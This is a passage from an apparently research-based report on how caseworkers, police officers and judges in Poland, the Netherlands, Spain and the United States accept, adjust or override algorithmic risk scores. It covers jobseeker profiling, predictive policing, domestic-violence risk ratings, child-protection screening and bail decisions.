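| Cannot say when she could start | 8 |
| Not convinced that she needs to work | 8 |
| Has not prepared a job application in the past month | 4 |
| **Total** | **60** |

The woman in this example falls into profile III by one point. If the caseworker had recorded that she prepared no application "because it has not been necessary", that answer would have scored 3 instead of 4, her total would have been 59, and she could have applied for every programme in profile II. The example only adds up the points, while the full formula also multiplied them by coefficients.

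### The points came before the law

Parliament passed the law on profiling in March 2014, specifying only that a person's profile should suit his or her needs. A ministry regulation in May listed 15 factors to consider, many of them vague. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, compared these texts with the questionnaire and its points. They also interviewed 12 people who had worked on the software or the law, and obtained internal ministry documents.

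Researchers found that the ministry had largely built the algorithm before the law it was meant to implement existed. Work began in June 2012, and by the end of January 2013 the team had a first version that assigned points to each answer. Twenty-four job centres tested the software that summer. The team finished the questionnaire in December, shortly before the ministry published its draft of the regulation. A member of the team recalled that the planned law was secret, so "we did some things a bit in the dark".

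Ministry officials and staff from eight job centres settled the questions and the initial points by discussion. A statistician joined later, but only to improve the questionnaire and adjust the formula until it put about 20 per cent of jobseekers in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III. Nobody estimated how likely a given person was to find work. The Polish ministry chose the size of each group first and fitted the points to it, whereas Kentucky's bail officials had started with a prediction and then chosen a threshold. In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent without telling parliament or the public, although it expected the change to affect hundreds of thousands of people. Only 2 per cent of jobseekers ended up in profile I, far below either target.

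The answer options also departed from what Polish law required of people. For one of the 15 factors, "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", the questionnaire listed things a person might do to find work, including moving abroad, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way and working without a contract. The law required a written employment contract and did not oblige anyone to accept such a long commute. Yet the ministry's handbook treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a good attitude.

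Some of those involved wanted to use the software to get round laws they disliked. Job centres had long complained that some people registered only to get health insurance, and the labour ministry had failed to win the finance ministry's approval for changing the rule that allowed this. The questionnaire gave such people extra points, which pushed them towards profile III. In Poland the ministry's managers kept most of the power and the statistician had little, although Bovens and Zouridis had expected system designers to gain power as agencies automated. The interviewees were recalling events from years earlier, but ministry documents and a dated e-mail exchange support the timeline.

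### Why caseworkers rarely changed a profile

The software recommended a profile, and the caseworker made the final decision. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), quote a 2015 ministry letter according to which caseworkers had changed 0.58 per cent of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, citing later research, put the figure below 4 per cent. Caseworkers knew they could override the software, since 49.3 per cent of them had done so at least once.

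Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that Polish caseworkers were reluctant to correct the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Their reluctance looks more like a response to a penalty for disagreeing than like real agreement or automation bias, although there are no figures on how many profiles they would have chosen differently on their own. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, sorts the influences on human oversight of algorithms into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and the Polish evidence includes something on each.

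The policy was contradictory because the ministry told caseworkers they had the last word but had introduced profiling to make decisions more uniform. Its handbook suggested changing a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This gave caseworkers a reason to distrust jobseekers, but the handbook offered little guidance on when to distrust the score.

Working conditions discouraged careful checks. In 2014 there was an average of 234 unemployed people per caseworker. Ministry figures from that December show that interviews averaged 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. The following year, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account of how the system ended, reports that staff lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned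 a change.

Caseworkers' views of their own job mattered too. Some believed that most people in profile III only wanted health insurance, and one said that because of the profile she didn't have to spend time on people she could not help. Flaszyńska (2020) notes that job centres had to contact jobseekers on an action plan at least every 60 days, though a telephone call or e-mail was enough. In one office, caseworkers met some people in profile III only twice a year. A caseworker with 234 clients therefore had a practical reason to accept a profile III result, even if it was wrong.

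The Polish software made accepting a jobseeker's profile easier than changing it. Caseworkers had to type a justification only if they disagreed with the result. They also saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change. They had to complete the questionnaire and give every jobseeker a profile, whereas Swiss advisers could leave the prediction unopened.

Polish job centres used the software in different ways. According to AlgorithmWatch, in many areas the software's result was in effect the decision. In others it was one part of a wider assessment, and sometimes caseworkers adjusted the result to what the jobseeker wanted. The law and the software were the same everywhere, so these differences must have come from the offices and the people in them.

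### Choosing the answers

A caseworker could also influence the profile without overriding it. Caseworkers asked jobseekers open questions without showing them the list of possible answers, so jobseekers might not think of one that would have helped them. Caseworkers sometimes skipped a question because they thought they already knew the answer. If a jobseeker would work abroad only for good pay, the caseworker had to decide whether that counted as willingness.

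Homelessness shows how much depended on this. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to find work and offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe three ways in which caseworkers dealt with this:

- Some picked the nearest answer on the list. One caseworker chose "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-search and self-presentation skills if it was personal hygiene.
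- Some asked further questions until they found another difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health or not being convinced of the need to work. The second of these carried the maximum 8 points.
- Some made sure that the person ended up in profile III, whatever the points came to.

Picking an answer to reach a particular result did not count as an override, as with the loan officers at the European bank. The Polish interviews show that caseworkers shaped the answers, but not how often this changed anyone's profile.

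Jobseekers could do little about a wrong answer, since they did not see which answers the caseworker had ticked and had no procedure for appealing against a profile. The profiling regulation, *rozporządzenie w sprawie profilowania pomocy dla bezrobotnego*, let a job centre set a new profile if the person's situation changed during the action plan, for example if their health got worse. This did not help someone whose caseworker had misunderstood them in the first interview.

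### How Polish profiling ended

The ministry kept the points secret because it feared jobseekers would cheat. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, took the ministry to court, and in 2016 the judges ruled that the scoring rules were public information. Publishing the rules helped people understand their profiles and, in some cases, manipulate them.

It also allowed researchers to examine the method. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that the algorithm did not meet basic standards for data quality or for the choice and use of a statistical model. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that excluding people in profile III from most programmes was discriminatory.

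Poland's human rights commissioner made the decisive challenge on procedural grounds, arguing that parliament, not a minister, should have decided what personal data the software could use. The Constitutional Tribunal agreed in 2018, in a ruling it records as unanimous, and the government abolished profiling in 2019. Parliament could have met this objection by moving the list of data into the statute, without changing the points, the five-minute interviews or the warning on the caseworker's screen.

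### Crime maps in Amsterdam and Berlin

Police forces also had to decide how far staff should follow software. Predictive policing systems use past crime data to estimate where offences such as burglary are most likely, so that commanders can send patrols there. *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations* (Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels, 2021) compared how the police in Amsterdam and Berlin worked with such systems.

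Meijer and his co-authors found what they call an "algorithmic cage" in Berlin, where the system strengthened control from above and left less room for professional judgement. In Amsterdam the software was closer to an "algorithmic colleague", and staff weighed its predictions against their own knowledge. The researchers explain the difference by the social norms in each force and by how managers and users understood the technology.

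This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two cities cannot prove it. The forces used different systems, so the software or the way each force introduced it may account for some of the contrast. The Polish job centres provide a different kind of support, because staff there varied in their use of a single national system.

### Analysts between the prediction and the patrol

Officers on patrol may never see the original prediction. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) spent 31 months studying how the Dutch police used a machine-learning system that predicted crime. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* describes the intelligence officers whose job was to translate the predictions for police managers.

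At first these analysts acted as messengers and passed the predictions on. Later they became interpreters and tried to explain what a prediction meant, which was difficult because they could not check the reasons behind it. In the end they acted as curators and replaced the algorithm's predictions with their own judgements. The managers could not inspect the algorithm either, so they depended on the analysts' account of it.

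Suppose the software marks six areas for extra patrols against burglary. An analyst removes one because the police have just arrested the man they suspect of the burglaries there, and adds another where colleagues have noticed a suspicious van. The manager sends patrols to all six areas on the new list. A study of the manager's decisions would find that the manager followed the software completely, although the analyst had replaced one of its six areas.

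The analyst in this example has private information and may well have improved the list. But the manager cannot tell whether a change was based on an arrest or a hunch, and if burglaries fall, the force may credit the software. The Dutch study explains how the analysts gained this influence, but does not show whether their choices prevented more crime than the original predictions would have.

### Risk levels for women who report violence

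Spanish police use a system called VioGén, which the interior ministry launched in 2007, to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a standard form about the attack, the man and the woman's circumstances. The software then calculates one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme", which determines how much police protection she receives. The officer may raise the level but not lower it.

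The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that examines algorithms, reported in its *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers kept the risk level the software computed in about 95 per cent of cases. Eticas argued that a system meant to support decisions was in practice making most of them. Eticas relied on public documents and interviews, so it could not test how many of the unchanged levels were wrong.

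Later figures on killings are alarming but hard to interpret. Satariano and Toll Pifarré reported in the *New York Times* in 2024 that a judicial review had covered 98 killings of abused women, and that VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at one of its two lowest risk levels. Most women in the system receive those ratings, so some killings would occur among them even if the software ranked risk well. For the same reason, the 55 deaths do not show how often an officer's own judgement would have been better.

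The interior ministry defended VioGén to the newspaper, saying that killings were too rare to predict accurately. Government figures showed that repeat attacks had fallen from 40 per cent of cases to about 15 per cent since 2007. That fall is encouraging, but it cannot all be credited to the score, because police protection, the courts and the way victims report violence may also have changed over those years.

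Spanish officers seldom raised the level, although fear of blame might have led them to do so often. They may have agreed with the software, lacked the time or staff to provide more protection, or expected the official score to shield them if something went wrong. The 95 per cent figure is not enough to tell which, nor is any other override rate on its own.

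## Risk scores at child-protection hotlines, 2016–2026

The Spanish police figures don't show whether officers would notice a wrong risk level. It would be unethical to test this by deliberately showing staff false scores when children may be in danger, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally showed staff wrong scores. Researchers in Colorado later obtained recordings of caseworkers discussing scores they disagreed with.

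### What the Allegheny score predicts

People report more than seven million American children to child-protection agencies each year, as Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues note in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). A caseworker decides whether to "screen in" each report, which usually means an investigation, or "screen out" the report and do nothing more. Wrongly screening out a report may leave a child to be hurt. A needless investigation puts a family under suspicion and takes up time that another child may need.

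In Allegheny County, the call worker recommends to a supervisor whether to investigate. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports an average of 25 to 35 minutes from the first question to the finished report. State law requires an investigation of any abuse allegation, so call workers mainly have discretion over suspected neglect and other less severe concerns. They can look up the family in a database with hundreds of facts about earlier reports, benefits, criminal cases and mental health.

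In August 2016 the county gave call workers a risk score based on the same kinds of records. One model predicts whether the agency will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether somebody will report the child again. The software turns each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score in the family. Suppose the older of two children scores 15 for another report and 9 for removal, while the younger scores 12 and 17. The call worker sees only the 17. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the software flags the case as a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor can approve screening it out.

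The two models predict removals and new reports, not maltreatment itself. The authorities decide whether to remove a child, and a teacher, doctor or neighbour decides whether to make a report. A child whose injuries nobody notices would therefore count as a low-risk case that turned out well. A high-risk prediction could also count as correct because a child's divorced parents keep reporting each other, even if both homes are safe.

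Call workers responded to the score. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares about 12,700 cases from before the tool's launch with 10,900 from after it. The share screened in rose from 65 to 77 per cent among cases that deserved a flag and fell from 61 to 49 per cent among the rest. No similar shift occurred between 2015 and early 2016, before the launch. The share of investigated families to whom the agency offered services, or whose earlier case it reopened, also rose from 25 to 33 per cent. This increase suggests that call workers were choosing cases somewhat better.

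### When the software showed the wrong score

Some of the software's database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. Most of the resulting errors were small, and more scores were too low than too high. The county did not fix the problem until February 2019. Call workers did not know about it, but the database they used still had the correct records.

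The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what call workers had seen. If workers had simply followed the number on the screen, they would have treated all cases with similar displayed scores alike. The first version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that they did not:

| Cases displayed with a score of 11 to 15 | Screened in | Of those, accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
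| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Displayed score was correct or too high | Around 30% | 15% |

Call workers were less successful at overriding scores that were too high. They screened in 57 per cent of the cases that the software flagged by mistake, compared with 66 per cent of all the cases it flagged.

Only 41 cases in the later version's data had a mistaken flag, too few for a firm conclusion. Call workers seemed to screen these cases in more often than similar cases without a flag, and the agency seemed less likely to offer the families services afterwards. This may reflect automation bias, or some call workers may have wanted to avoid persuading a supervisor.

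The fault also did not affect cases at random. Cases scored too low may have been more dangerous in ways that even the correct score did not capture, so call workers may have reacted to the danger without noticing that the score was wrong. For example, if a caller describes small children left alone overnight, a worker has good reason to investigate whether the screen shows 12 or 17. The study is good evidence that call workers did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that they could recognise a faulty one.

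### New and experienced call workers

The researchers thought call workers coped with the fault partly because they could check the original records and many had learned to screen cases before the score existed. Newer workers lacked that experience and might not know how to manage without the software, so staff turnover was a concern.

Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with decisions by 76 call workers between December 2016 and December 2019. Eleven had handled at least 300 cases before the launch and 300 after it. Another 16 were regular staff who had started later, and 49 were temporary workers. Experienced staff screened in more cases at each displayed score, after allowing for the allegations and the people involved. The decisions of less experienced staff followed the score more closely.

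Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experienced staff were better at compensating for the wrong scores. That is somewhat reassuring, but call workers may have compensated mostly by listening to the caller, which people can learn without having done the job before the tool was introduced. The researchers also could not tell whether the experienced workers' extra investigations protected children or disturbed more families unnecessarily, because they had no reliable measure of which children came to harm.

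### Race and poverty in Allegheny County

Call workers had long investigated a larger share of the reports about Black children than of other reports. Critics of the tool feared that it would widen this gap. The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the workers' decisions with a simulation in which the agency investigates the highest-scoring cases automatically, while keeping the total number of investigations the same:

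| Share of cases screened in | At least one Black child | No Black child | Poorer neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 58% | 57% |
| Score alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 65% | 54% |

The racial gap was 9 percentage points both before and after the launch, but would have been 15 points if decisions had been based on the score alone. The gap between neighbourhoods would have been 11 points instead of 1. The actual gaps were smaller because call workers also considered other things, such as the content of the call. They responded to the score itself in much the same way whatever the child's race, rather than overriding it more often for one group. Cheng and colleagues (2022), cited by Eiermann and colleagues, also credit caseworkers with reducing the racial disparities in an algorithm's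 decisions, although their interview study relied on workers recalling what they had done.

A smaller gap is not necessarily more accurate. Call workers were correcting an error if the county's records exaggerate the danger to Black children, but if the danger in these cases really was greater, they may have missed some children who needed help.

The fault also makes it harder to compare children with the same displayed score. Cheng and Chouldechova found that call workers screened in Black children more often than white children at almost every displayed score, but white children were more likely to have a score that was too high. Among children with a displayed score of 12, for instance, a larger share of the white children should have had a lower score. After adjusting for this and other case features, they concluded that race did not explain the remaining difference.

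### Two randomised trials

Allegheny's before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes in the agency. Douglas County, Colorado, therefore randomised which teams of caseworkers could see scores from its own tool. The teams meet to read each report and decide together whether to assign it for investigation.

The score, again from 1 to 20, predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The model uses 460 facts from child-protection and benefit records, but nothing from the current report. The predicted chance of removal was less than 5 per cent for a child with a score below 9 and 35 per cent for a child with a score of 20.

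Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results of the trial in 2025. Eiermann and colleagues describe the effects as unexpectedly modest. Teams with access to the score were slightly more likely to assign high-risk cases for investigation and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones.

Grimon and Mills reported more encouraging results from another randomised trial in 2025. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that giving caseworkers a similar tool made the agency's interventions more accurate, reduced the number of injuries that hospitals reported and narrowed racial and economic disparities. The hospital figures are valuable because they do not depend on whether the agency chose to act. The two trials differ enough that neither establishes how such a tool would work in a third county.

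### Inside the Douglas County meetings

Eiermann and colleagues, three of whom had run the Douglas County trial, studied what caseworkers said in meetings to try to find out why the trial's effects were small. The county filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 surviving recordings cover 207 reports. Only some of these reports went to teams that could see a risk score.

A typical discussion took about 12 minutes. The team spent 3 minutes on the family's history and 4.5 on the new report, then nearly 3 minutes debating what to do. The county told teams to look at the score only after this first assessment. This order let the researchers hear what a team thought before and after seeing the score.

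When the score matched their view, caseworkers noted it and moved on. One said a low number "sounds about right". The researchers never heard anyone question a score that matched the team's view.

Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the caseworkers, because the team had to either investigate or close the case and these scores did not favour either choice. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and added, "I don't know what that means." The county had supplied the scores without a threshold for investigating. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, so a team could have set its own threshold, for example by investigating every child with more than a 10 per cent chance of removal, but no team did. As a result, the scores helped least with uncertain cases, where the caseworkers most needed help.

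Teams talked most about scores that contradicted them, but they usually looked for a fault in the tool and kept their decision. They tended to give one of three explanations:

- The score relied too much on the past. One team screened out a case with a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the earlier problems.
- The score gave too much weight to one kind of fact. In another case, caseworkers blamed a high score on the parents' drinking, although the report said that the parents had been sober for two weeks.
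- The score missed the context. Teams screened out four reports because the family already had a social worker or a parent already had a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor.

Some of these objections were sound. The tool ignored the current report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been injured. Others rested on a misunderstanding, since caseworkers often assumed that the score reflected a parent's criminal record, which they could see on their screens but the model did not use. They had received three hours of training, though some admitted that they had not read the materials. Because they only looked for errors in scores they disliked, they had little chance of noticing when the tool and the team were both wrong.

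The researchers found two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In the first, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the second, a team had screened out an allegation of sexual abuse because the agency already had another open report about the child. A score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the other report. Both changes led to more scrutiny of the families, which fits the trial's finding that the score mattered mainly for high-risk cases.

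Blame came up at least once, when a team that had screened out a report worried that a supervisor might reverse the decision "because of the score". Most teams showed no such concern, and the county, unlike Allegheny, did not require a supervisor's approval to depart from a high score.

The researchers found no significant relationship between the scores and the final decisions, but with so few cases, they could easily have missed a modest one. Even if there was none, caseworkers may still have considered risk carefully, because they were judging a new allegation, while the scores were based on the family's history.

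The recordings come from one county, soon after it introduced the tool. Caseworkers knew researchers would watch them, and one mentioned it during a meeting, so they may have been more careful than usual or more eager to show independence. The county has since updated the tool and changed how its teams meet. Still, the transcripts suggest why accurate scores can have little effect. Teams treated the score as confirmation when it agreed with them, dismissed it as a mistake when it disagreed, and found it useless when it fell in between.

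### Did the effect wear off?

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a larger, unnamed county in the western United States that introduced a score for similar teams in December 2021. For technical reasons, the leader of a morning meeting could display the score but the leader of an afternoon meeting could not. The researchers used this difference as a natural experiment, analysing about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023.

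They estimate that teams using the score screened in fewer low- and medium-risk children, and that the score had no clear effect on how many high-risk children were screened in. This is nearly the reverse of the Douglas County trial's results. In their most detailed analysis, the drop for low- and medium-risk children was about 7 percentage points larger than for the lowest-risk children, but the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

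The colour of the display may have mattered too. The screen changed from orange to red when a child moved from "high" to "very high" risk. Children just above this boundary were more likely to face a formal investigation than children just below it, although their predicted risks were almost the same. Other colour changes mostly made no difference. The county had not recommended an action for any colour, but caseworkers may have read red as a recommendation to investigate.

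Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the score's effects were concentrated in the first months and later weakened, even though teams consulted it more often over time. Caseworkers may have learned to open the dashboard and disregard it, much as Kentucky's judges drifted back to their old habits. Or they may have learned which families tend to score high and applied this knowledge in the afternoons as well, which would shrink the difference between mornings and afternoons even though the tool still influenced decisions. The researchers doubt this distorted their results, because caseworkers joined screening meetings only a few times a month. A third possibility is that the predictions became less accurate as the pandemic changed who reported families.

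The finding is uncertain. The study is a working paper, and its main text gives no month-by-month estimates of the decline. It describes comparing mornings with afternoons before and after the launch, but later says that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 per cent of cases and afternoon teams 37 per cent, but without reliable earlier data it is unclear how much of that gap already existed. Vaithianathan works at the university centre that helped to build the Douglas County tool, although the study's results do little to promote such tools.

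### Records about poor families

Critics argue that child-protection scores penalise families for using public services. Allegheny's model draws on benefit and behavioural-health records, so a mother treated for depression through a public programme may appear in its data when a mother with a private therapist does not. If the agency then watches the first mother more closely, its findings can feed back into the model, as they could in the Dutch benefits department. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, say there is evidence that such systems disproportionately target low-income and minority communities. They also report, from two years of fieldwork at one agency, that caseworkers had to do extra work to fix problems the algorithms caused.

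Supporters of the tools answer that caseworkers already use these records, but inconsistently. Haim and Vaithianathan argue that a model weighs the same history in the same way for every family and relies less on a caseworker's subjective impressions. Their county's model leaves out race and disability, and the Douglas County model leaves out parents' criminal records. Other facts can still stand in for race, as they can for nationality in DWP's model. Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did, but the teams were deciding whether a new allegation justified an investigation, not predicting removals.

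Supporters also have some evidence that the tools may help the families critics worry about. Haim and Vaithianathan cite a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which found that Allegheny's tool reduced racial disparities in screening, case openings and removals. The researchers who studied the software fault found no change in the racial gap in screening. Both results are more favourable than those of the simulation in which the score alone decided, so the critics' case is stronger against an agency that makes the score binding than against one whose caseworkers can override it.

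The argument also concerns how much data agencies collect. Saxena and Guha note that the federal government has offered agencies more money to adopt a new information system that exchanges data with courts, schools and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The system could give future risk models more information about poor families than about rich ones.

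## Do overrides improve decisions? Bail courts and job centres, 2018–2026

Nobody could say whether Allegheny County's experienced call workers were right to investigate more families than their newer colleagues did. Bail courts and job centres keep better records of what happens after a decision. Court records show whether a released defendant missed a hearing or was arrested again, and job centre records usually show whether somebody found work. Researchers have used these records to test whether officials improve on a recommendation when they override it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still say there is limited evidence on when judges' overrides help, partly because the most important outcomes are missing from the records.

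### The missing outcomes

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 80 and detains 20. Of the 80 released, 12 (15 per cent) miss court or are arrested again before their case ends, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. An algorithm that also had to release 80 people would choose 70 of those the judge released and 10 of those the judge detained. Nine of the shared 70 committed misconduct. The other ten were in jail, so nobody knows what they would have done. The misconduct rate among the algorithm's 80 could be anywhere from 11 per cent, if none of the ten would have committed misconduct, to 24 per cent, if all of them would have. It is therefore impossible to tell from the court's records whether the judge or the algorithm would have the lower rate.

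This is the selective labels problem, in which researchers see the outcome of only some decisions. They cannot solve it by assuming that the ten detained people resembled released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for something the algorithm did not consider, such as threats to a witness described in the police report.

A fair comparison also needs the same release rate, so that the judge and the algorithm differ only in whom they release. If the algorithm released only the 50 safest defendants and the judge released 80, the algorithm's releases would probably lead to less misconduct even if both ranked everyone in the same order. The judge's overrides would then show only that she accepts more risk, which is a policy choice, not a prediction error.

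### Learning from lenient judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes for a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. About 60 bail judges worked there in rotating shifts, and defendants got whichever judge was on duty. Judges on comparable shifts therefore saw similar defendants on average. Even so, some judges released just over 70 per cent of defendants and others released more than 95 per cent.

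In the example above, the researcher needs to know what the misconduct rate would be if a judge released all 80 of the defendants with the lowest scores. The researcher can measure this directly if some judge released everyone with such scores. If no judge is that lenient, the researcher can extend a trend. Judges who release 90 per cent of these defendants might have a misconduct rate of 12 per cent, and judges who release 95 per cent a rate of 12.5 per cent. Extending the line to 100 per cent gives a rate of 13 per cent for the algorithm, lower than the first judge's 15 per cent.

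The method assumes that the trend continues beyond the data, but usually only a short way, because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score. Without that assumption, the data would have been almost useless, since the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent when Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant.

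### Bail judges against the algorithm

The study covered nearly 38,000 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report that scored the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16 per cent of defendants. The report also included facts that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charge and whether the person was homeless. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes.

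Judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain. At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, estimates that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. The abstract of the version in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same shares.

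An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9 per cent, but it would have been an estimated 14.7 per cent if judges had released everybody. If that is right, judges tended to detain people who were less risky than those they released. This result is less secure than the comparison with the algorithm, because the 69 per cent has a standard error of 14 percentage points and relies on extending the trend to a hypothetical case in which judges detain no one. The 90 per cent figure from the comparison with the algorithm fell only to 87 per cent when the researchers extended the trend no further than the most lenient judge and made assumptions favourable to the other judges about the remaining defendants.

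Some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes about risk. The study counts a defendant as detained if the judge set money bail and the defendant could not pay it, so detention depends on the defendant's savings as well as the judge's view of the danger.

Other research on bail judges reaches a similar conclusion but gives a lower figure. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this estimate is a minimum, it does not contradict the 90 per cent figure, which comes from a different city and test.

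### What distinguished the better judges

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records, so they did not succeed by deferring to it. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the better group, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

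The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues modelled each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used, much as Liu had done for Chinese loan officers. The better judges' decisions led to less misconduct than the modelled decisions would have, and the weaker judges' decisions led to more. The weaker judges would therefore have done better by applying their usual approach to the recorded facts and ignoring everything else.

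Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither was a strong predictor of risk. They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than the better judges, who more often ordered supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances.

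Albright mentions that judges made harsher decisions after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The weaker judges also accounted for this change. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly moved.

Some of the judges labelled "better" probably did worse than the algorithm, though. The estimates for individual judges were imprecise, and the researchers put a judge in this group whenever the probability that he or she did worse was below 90 per cent. Because of this imprecision, a court that took discretion away from particular judges would make mistakes, but tracking results could still help. Judges estimated to be 1 percentage point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases were, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

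### A randomised trial in Dane County

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues report a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases. They believe it was the first such trial in a real-world setting. Clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment, the score that Kentucky adopted in 2013, for every case. They gave it to the judge, with a recommendation, only if the case number was even. The judge also had a police account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

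In the first year, the judge released people on a signed promise, without cash bail, in 705 of 948 cases with the score and 705 of 943 cases without it. But equal totals can hide changes in individual cases. The clerks calculated the recommendation even when they withheld it, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, could check how often the judge's decision differed from a recommendation the judge had not seen. This is D, the figure missing from the example of the invented benefit office.

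| | Recommendation withheld | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Recommendation was cash bail, judge required none | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Recommendation was no cash bail, judge required it | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the recommendation reduced disagreement from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent of cases, so it removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements.

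To find out whether the judge's decisions had improved, the researchers counted two kinds of mistake. The judge could require cash from someone who would have behaved without it, or release someone without cash who then committed misconduct. Nobody can observe the first kind directly, but random assignment makes it possible to compare the totals. Suppose two random groups of 100 people each contain the same unknown number, *k*, who would commit misconduct if released without cash bail:

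- **Without the score**, the judge requires cash from 25 people, and 20 of the others commit misconduct. The 25 must include the remaining *k* − 20 risky people, so 45 − *k* of them faced cash bail needlessly. The total number of mistakes is 20 + 45 − *k*, or 65 − *k*.
- **With the score**, the judge requires cash from 27 people, and 19 of the others commit misconduct. By the same reasoning, 46 − *k* people faced cash bail needlessly, and the total is again 65 − *k*.

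In this example, the score made no difference to the number of mistakes, and the researcher can tell this without knowing *k*. In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement from the score. They also estimated that the recommendation alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash from more people who would have behaved. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

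The Dane County comparison did not hold the release rate equal, which may partly explain why its result seems to contradict the finding that an algorithm beat most judges elsewhere. The score's recommendation was cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge required it in about 25 per cent. A stricter threshold produces more needless bail even if the score ranks people well, so a more lenient one might have closed some of the gap. Nobody in the trial received a decision from the score alone, so the researchers could estimate its performance only as a range.

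The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report that decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45 per cent were released on a signed promise when the score was available, compared with 58 per cent when it was not. But 28 per cent of people in cases with a score committed a new offence, compared with 27 per cent in cases without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

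Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones in this county, and the type of bail seemed to affect the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people. If the second explanation is correct, even perfect predictions could not have prevented much misconduct.

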